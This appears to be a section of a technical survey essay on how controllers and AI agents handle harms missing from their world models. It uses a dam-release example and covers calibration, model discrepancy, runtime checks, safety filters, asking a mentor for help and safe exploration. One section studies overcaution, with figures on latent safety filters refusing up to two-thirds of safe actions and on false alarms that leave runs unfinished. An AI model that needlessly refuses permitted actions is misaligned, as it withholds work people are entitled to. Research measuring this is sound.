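*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) gives a more hopeful answer for models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, for every set of predictions it gives, the event happens at a rate equal to the mean of that set. Converted into flood probabilities, the five predictions for plan B are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.10. If the ensemble is calibrated, a flood follows on 10% of the occasions when it gives these five values.

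Equivalently, the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the true frequency must equal the variance of the predictions, which is 0.013 here. If floods followed on 40% of those occasions, the average squared distance would be 0.103. The excess of 0.09 is the square of the error in the mean prediction.

Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the members' predictions gives no information about the event beyond the mean. Two plans with a mean flood probability of 0.10 then flood equally often, even if the members agree about one and disagree about the other. Hoarau considers this complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues. Bias may make it impossible to estimate epistemic uncertainty in general, but the individual predictions of a model that passes the calibration test can still deserve trust.

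The theorem gives limited help in finding what a model leaves out. If half of all bottles are full, a model that assigns every pour a 50% chance of spilling is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones. The theorem also removes one reason to treat disagreement as a warning, because wide disagreement in a calibrated model doesn't make the predicted event more likely than the mean prediction indicates.

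Hoarau's experiments also suggest that calibration depends on the model's assumptions being right. A simple Bayesian classifier that separates classes with a straight boundary was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data of the kind it assumes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was among the worst calibrated of the methods the test was meant for. The test also needs many outcomes for similar predictions. There are no outcomes for dam releases of 90 units, and an ensemble that predicts floods makes no prediction about the bank that could be checked.

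### Allowing for the model's error in advance

Statisticians who fit computer simulations to measurements have another way to handle omissions. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed adding a term for the simulation's own error, so that

measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where η is the simulation's output under conditions x with adjustable settings θ, and δ is the model discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) explains that δ is normally not zero, because simulations rest on simplifications that don't hold in reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a prior called a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) summarizes what they hoped to gain, namely an acknowledgment of the additional uncertainty and some protection against overfitting θ.

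Suppose the flow through one of the dam's gates is 10w − 0.5w² when the gate is open by w, but the simulation assumes a flow of θw. For small openings, the true ratio of flow to opening is close to 10. An engineer who fits the simulation to exact measurements at openings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets θ = 8.33. Repeating the same measurements makes the estimate look more certain without moving it closer to 10. At an opening of 8, the simulation predicts a flow of about 67, but the real flow is 48.

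There are ways to notice this. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) warns that ignoring such errors often leads to overconfident estimates, and that different parts of the data may give incompatible ones. In the example, openings of 1 and 2 give θ = 9.1, while 3 and 4 give 8.18. An engineer who compared the two estimates would see that the formula was wrong, though neither looks strange alone. Misfit can also inflate the noise estimate, as it does in neural networks. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified blood-flow model whose mismatch with the true process could be varied. The fit overestimated the noise in the pressure measurements more as the mismatch grew. Including a discrepancy term made the estimate accurate.

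But the data alone can't separate δ from θ. At the gate, θ = 10 with δ = −0.5w² fits every measurement between openings of 1 and 4, and so does θ = 8.33 with a smaller correction. At an opening of 8, the first gives 48 if its correction continues in the same form, while the second gives about 67 if its correction fades away outside the data. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this problem in 2014 using a simple machine that they modeled with a straight line. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), they found that a systematic discrepancy still biased the estimate of θ, and that the only way to reduce the bias was to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

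Extra measurements can help distinguish a wrong setting from a wrong model. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) mentions calibrating on several outputs or under several operating conditions. For the gate, one measurement at an opening of 8 would settle most of the question.

A discrepancy term improves on an ensemble by assuming that the model is wrong and letting engineers state how wrong they think it might be where they have no data. But δ describes errors in something they measure. Releases of 50 have always turned out as predicted, so the estimated discrepancy there is close to zero, with little uncertainty. To allow for the bank, the engineers would have to add a discrepancy for a quantity they have never recorded, and choose its size entirely by judgment.

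### When an alarm is still evidence

Uncertainty can still be a useful sign that a model omits something. Model builders usually leave out things that made no difference under the conditions they studied. If a missing variable mattered there, it would often spoil predictions, and someone would look for the cause. The remaining omissions should therefore matter more often in unfamiliar conditions, where ensembles also tend to disagree. If so, using that disagreement to flag unfamiliar plans also indirectly helps detect harms missing from the model.

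To illustrate how much this could help, suppose that 2% of plans have a harmful unmodeled effect, and that the uncertainty alarm goes off for 60% of those plans and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 plans, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful unmodeled effect | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No such effect | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Share with a harmful effect | 11% | 0.9% | 2% |

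An alarm raises a plan's estimated risk of a harmful effect from 2% to 11%, which may well justify a closer look. The absence of an alarm lowers it only to 0.9%. If a controller carried out 100 plans that raised no alarm, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one had a harmful effect would be about 59%.

A better detector of unfamiliar situations would improve this only slightly. Suppose the present one flags 95% of unfamiliar plans and 5% of familiar ones, whether or not they are harmful. If it flags 60% of harmful plans, then about 61% of harmful plans are unfamiliar. A perfect detector would flag all of those, but a plan that raised no alarm would still carry about a 0.8% risk of harm, because some harmful plans are familiar.

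*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should represent their ignorance with credal sets and similar tools, so that they "know when they do not know". In the paper's comparisons, such models recognized unfamiliar images, such as pictures from a collection they weren't trained on, better than ensembles and several Bayesian methods did. This is evidence that the methods detect novelty, but image tests can't establish how often unmodeled harm is novel, however good the results.

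Nobody knows the real alarm rates, because measuring them would require cases where someone later discovered what the model had missed. The robot experiments gave mixed results. Uncertainty didn't rise on the slippery surfaces used by Khan and Šiljak and by Cao and Bansal, which changed the effects of familiar actions. But UNISafe flagged the sudden jerk of the tomato-throwing arm, which was an unfamiliar action.

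When damage builds up slowly, a model's uncertainty can fall as the danger grows. Every release of 50 units adds another record, which tends to make the ensemble more certain about the next release, but it also wears away a little more of the bank. The controller's uncertainty is then lowest just before the bank collapses.

### Checking predictions against measurements

An effect that left no trace in past records may leave one later, so a controller can keep comparing its predictions with what happens. Cao and Bansal's filter does this with camera images. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a version with proofs, for systems whose physics people can write as equations.

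Their running example is a water tank with a current level x and a maximum level m. A controller sets the net inflow f, and at most ε seconds pass before it can change f again. The first step is to prove that the model is safe. If f never exceeds (m − x)/ε, the tank gains at most m − x before the next decision and can't overflow. The second step derives from the same model, by formal proof, the conditions that any two successive measurements must satisfy. The most important one is

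new level = old level + f × elapsed time.

The third step is to check these conditions while the real tank is running. With an inflow of 0.5 liters per second for 2 seconds, a tank holding 10 liters should end up with 11. If the sensor shows 10.8, and the difference is larger than the sensor's error, the proof no longer applies and the controller switches to a fallback. The cause may be a leak. The model has no variable for leaks, but the check can detect this omission because a leak changes the volume of water, which the model does predict.

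An alarm triggered only by an overflow would come too late, although it would be simpler to check for. Detecting a mismatch in the level can also come too late, so Mitsch and Platzer add a check before each action. It tests whether the next state could be unsafe if reality deviated from the model by up to a fixed amount, which someone has to supply. They point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

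The method samples only the variables that matter to the model and its safety condition. The basic theorem assumes that everything else stays constant. An extension drops this assumption for variables that are irrelevant to both, such as the temperature of the water. This seems harmless for temperature, but a corroding tank wall would also count as irrelevant. As long as the wall holds, the water level matches every prediction and the check passes. The theorem remains correct because it guarantees only that the level stays between zero and m.

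A check that compares only successive readings can miss a slow change. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) considers an aircraft that measures another aircraft's constant speed with a sensor that may be off by 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. If the readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, each differs from the last by only 0.15, and a check on successive pairs finds nothing wrong. But the first reading implies a true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the third implies one between 0.70 and 0.90. No constant speed fits both, so a check that uses the whole history detects the drift at the third reading.

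This works for a hidden quantity that the model includes and whose measurement error has a known limit. Kim and colleagues call such quantities known unknowns, in contrast to the unknown unknowns that are missing from a learned model. If an unknown unknown gradually shifts something the model predicts, a history of measurements can still expose it.

Suppose erosion at the dam widens the channel and lowers the river at the town's gauge by a millimeter a day. Individual readings vary by about 5 centimeters, so comparing each day's reading with the model's prediction would not reveal the change for months. But after 50 days, the average of the latest 25 readings would be almost 4 centimeters below the prediction, nearly four times its standard error. The engineers would then have a reason to inspect the channel before the bank failed. They would lose this warning if they retrained the world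 model every few weeks on the newest readings, because the model would then predict the lower levels. And if the bank kept its shape until it failed, no reading would contradict the model before the flood.

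## What does this caution cost, and when should an agent ask for help?

If a release of 90 units is harmless, a controller that keeps choosing plan A gives up the extra value every day. It also collects no evidence that the release is harmless, because it never tries it.

False alarms are another drawback of caution. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar steps and its errors are independent, a run of 500 steps contains at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. For 95% of such runs to finish without one, the rate would have to be about 0.01% per step, and conformal calibration needs nearly 10,000 held-out examples to guarantee a rate that low. The harm depends on how the agent responds to an alarm. A robot that pauses for a second each time loses about five seconds per run, but one that abandons its task at the first alarm almost never finishes. Even with its carefully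 calibrated threshold, UNISafe left up to 28% of runs unfinished.

The confident region also goes out of date. Suppose sediment slowly narrows the river channel while the controller releases 50 units every day. The controller's records of releases at 60 predate the change, so a detector still counts 60 as familiar. The engineers could discard old records, but the region would then shrink toward 50, the only release the controller has made recently.

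### How much refusal is unavoidable?

A filter may refuse safe actions because its classifier is poor, or because the latent state it works on doesn't distinguish them from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, from November 2026, measures the second cause. It groups recorded steps with similar latent states and actions into cells, then computes the overlap, which is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a hazard.

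Suppose the dam's records held 1,000 safe days and one flood, and 200 of the safe days fell into the same cell as the flood. The overlap would be 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the flood only by rejecting those 200 days too. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe steps that such a filter can reject while still rejecting every recorded hazard.

In the paper's experiment, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and if it rejects them, the ball brakes. The paper compares three representations: the planner's own latent state, a latent state trained jointly on prediction and safety labels, and a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone. Each gets the same kind of classifier, calibrated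 to miss the same share of hazards.

| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused, 0.2% of hazards missed | Same, 2% missed | Same, 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 66.8% | 30.2% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 64.3% | 31.8% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 28.0% | 16.1% | 4.4% |

The trained filters refuse far fewer actions than one would expect from the overlap, because they can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, so it is better for comparing representations than for predicting refusals. Some of the overcaution comes from the classifier, which still refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level when given the true positions of the ball and the block.

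At that level, the filter on the planner's latent state missed about 2% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The paper also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The latent-state filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did in 86% of pairs. A filter can therefore refuse many safe actions and still be nearly unable to recognize one kind of danger.

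The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter. It also reached 72% when the filter used the separate encoder, but only 39% and 32% when it used the other two representations. These results come from one maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but not information missing from the camera images. No record from the dam contains a collapsed bank, so the overlap for that hazard would be zero.

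### When stopping is not safe

The paper's safety guarantee also depends on the brake, which is the backup policy. The paper defines a state as recoverable if the backup policy, started from that state, avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a state where it can safely continue forever. Using the backup policy in a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so the agent can always safely refuse an action there. The ball can safely continue forever because it comes to rest and stays there. A robot arm can usually stop safely too, but an aircraft can't stop in midair.

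At the dam, even releasing nothing is outside the confident region, because the records start at 20 units. It also lets the reservoir fill. Suppose a storm brings 80 units a day for five days and the reservoir has room for 120. With no release, the reservoir is full after a day and a half. If the controller releases 60 a day from the start, the storm adds only 100 and the reservoir doesn't overflow. The controller can also release 50 a day for the first two days and then switch to 60, but after a third day at 50, no release in the confident region can prevent an overflow, so it should ask the operator before the third day.

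If the controller misses that deadline, every option is unfamiliar. Under a rule against releases above 60, it would still pick 60, because the action is familiar even though the overflow it leads to is not. It should compare the worst outcomes instead. If a flood from releasing 90 counts as a loss of 26 and an overflow could destroy the dam, a loss of 100, then 90 has the better worst case. The controller should call for help but act in the meantime, because waiting also has consequences. If there is time, it should raise the release in stages and watch the river after each one, since a small step is easier to correct.

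No method can guarantee a good result in this position. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that either acts or abstains. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. If every situation is far from anything familiar, acting may be good every time or disastrous every time. An agent that ever acts risks disaster, and one that always abstains may miss a gain in every round. Their result assumes that abstaining is safe, which isn't true at the dam in a storm.

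### Asking someone who knows

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why an agent may need help. One of two actions earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap where every later reward is 0. If the agent can't tell which is which, no algorithm does well in both possible worlds. The usual theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again.

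Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and the advisor's habits. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It delegates a decision unless the advisor might take the planned action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. The agent doesn't need a definition of a trap because Kosoy assumes the advisor never enters one. The agent can also outperform the advisor, who only has to choose the best action occasionally. An advisor who picked randomly among safe actions would meet this requirement, even though an agent that always delegated to that advisor would do badly.

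*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only what a mentor would do in the situations where it asks. To use these answers in other situations, it assumes local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose in the current situation. The difference in payoff is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

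That assumption alone is not enough. For example, situations might lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, with the safe one of two actions varying unpredictably from section to section. With L = 1, a wrong action raises the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0025 percentage points on average. But an agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, even though the mentor never fails. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows.

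The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent limits how many mistakes it makes by giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, and by occasionally asking for help at random to keep those weights accurate. It limits how dangerous each mistake can be by also asking whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

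Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to worlds where actions change later states and the agent must also earn reward. They compare the agent's rewards with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing as well as possible afterward.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L. The agent maximizes its average expected reward and hands over to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to an unprecedented event bringing −L forever, the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the agent hands over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). The agent also hands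 over to a mentor at random, with a probability that falls over time.

In the following table, T is the number of rounds, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and h is Kosoy's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

| Work | Guarantee | How often the agent asks | What the helper must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Total regret against the best policy of about h^(3/4) | About h^(1/4) times | How to avoid every trap, and sometimes the best action |
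| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, of about T^(−1/(2n+1)) | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times | A safe action in each situation |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Total reward lost, compared with the mentor, of about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times | An action that is safe and earns good reward |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Clearly worse than the best mentor in at most about T^(2/3) rounds | About T^(2/3) rounds, plus a fixed number for safety | A safe action, without having to recognize every catastrophe |

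Kosoy's agent rarely asks for help. Making the horizon 16 times longer only doubles the number of requests. But the bounds also grow roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, and the theory covers only finitely many states.

The bounds based on distance apply to infinitely many states but weaken quickly as situations become more complex. Over a million rounds, the 2024 formulas give an added risk of 0.01 with 100,000 requests for help when n = 1, and a risk of 0.52 with about 720,000 requests when n = 10. The 2025 formula gives about 32,000 requests for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, their bounds are barely better than asking every time, and that the agent needs to measure unfamiliarity perfectly. They expect that an initial dataset, like the dam's records, could improve the bounds considerably.

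The "fixed number" for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can also be very large. If p is about one in a million, as it is for a 20-bit check, L has to be about two million. With γ = 0.99 and a prior probability of 0.1 for the true world, their bound then allows about 480 million safety handovers. The agent may need far fewer, but nobody has tested it, and its beliefs are uncomputable. It also hands over before harmless new events, so it can't achieve any easily described outcome that its mentors never would.

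In less dangerous settings, an agent can learn when to ask for help by getting stuck. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents on control tasks to recognize irreversible states, avoid them, and request help after entering one. These agents needed fewer interventions than agents trained with earlier methods. This approach works when a person can undo the mistake, for example by putting a fallen object back on the table.

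### Widening the region step by step

An agent can also enlarge its confident region on its own if it starts somewhere safe and moves outward in small steps. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, does this when tuning a system's settings. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far and tries only settings whose safety it can infer with high confidence. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several safety constraints and used it to tune a flying quadrotor. The method finds the best setting it can reach through safe ones, so it misses any better setting beyond a dangerous range.

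A simplified dam example shows how the steps work. Suppose the town floods when the river rises above 5.5 meters, a release of 60 units brings it to 3.5 meters, and the engineers assume each further unit adds at most 0.1 meters. The controller can then safely try 80 units. If the river reaches only 4.5 meters, the controller can try 90 next.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumed maximum of 0.1 meters per unit. Each unit actually adds 0.05 meters. If the engineers had assumed at most 0.04, the controller could have gone straight to 110 and flooded the town. If they had assumed 1 meter, it would have needed 28 trials to reach 90, and measurement errors might have stopped it altogether.

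SafeOpt depends on a similar limit, an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, which measures how sharply the function can vary. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), engineers currently have no way to derive this limit from what they usually know. Setting it too low can easily lead to safety violations, and setting it too high can leave the algorithm stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice, and proposes LoSBO as an alternative. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It criticizes LoSBO-style methods for needing a limit on the function's slope, which is also hard to estimate.

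When a system moves between states, the agent must also be able to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it safely and return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the same idea when actions have random outcomes. The dam's operators can't recover the water from a trial release, even if they close the gates afterward.

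Recent methods rely more on learned world models. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a policy to satisfy the safety constraints in every sampled model. They prove that learning stays safe with high probability under certain regularity conditions, and they tested the method on real robots. If the dam's engineers used their five ensemble members this way, with a flood limit of 0.10, the controller could not try 90 yet, because two members' predictions exceed the limit. It could try a smaller increase for which all five predictions stay within the limit, and the engineers could then retrain the members on the result.

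*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a conservative policy, which it assumes is safe, and tracks epistemic uncertainty as the agent learns. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) alternates between finding the largest region where the agent can stay safe and using data from that region to make the model less uncertain. It stops when neither the region nor the model can improve further. The paper's practical algorithm violated no constraints on classic control tasks.

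Liaw and Plaut's agent also explores without a helper. It acts within a trusted distance of familiar situations until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful, and abstains everywhere else. Mistakes within that distance must therefore be tolerable. Liaw and Plaut leave situations that drift over time to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover a channel that slowly fills with sediment.

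### What if the helper doesn't know either?

As with Cohen and Hutter's mentor, an operator who has never examined the riverbank would probably approve a release of 50, if the controller asked at all. None of the guarantees rules this out. Kosoy assumes that the advisor avoids every trap, Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may repeat a disaster that a mentor has already caused. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no one can act as a safe mentor for it.

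This objection is strongest when the helper has the same information as the model. A second engineer who reads the same records adds little, but an operator who walks along the river may notice cracks. Helpers are probably most useful for spotting unmodeled effects when they can observe something the agent can't.

But the theory doesn't cover that case well. In all four frameworks, the helper's choice depends only on the state or history that the agent also sees. An operator who approved 50 units yesterday and refuses today because of a crack would look inconsistent to the agent, which sees the same reservoir level and forecast on both days. The agent might treat the refusal as noise, or apply yesterday's answer again tomorrow. The operator therefore needs to be able both to choose the next release and to tell the engineers about the crack, so that they can add the bank to the model.

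In these frameworks, asking for help less and less often also counts as success. But when damage builds up slowly, the engineers should keep some randomly timed checks, however familiar the situation looks. If cracks are visible for 200 days before the bank fails, and the controller asks for an inspection on a random 1% of days, the chance that someone looks in time is about 87%, compared with about 18% if it asks on 0.1% of days.
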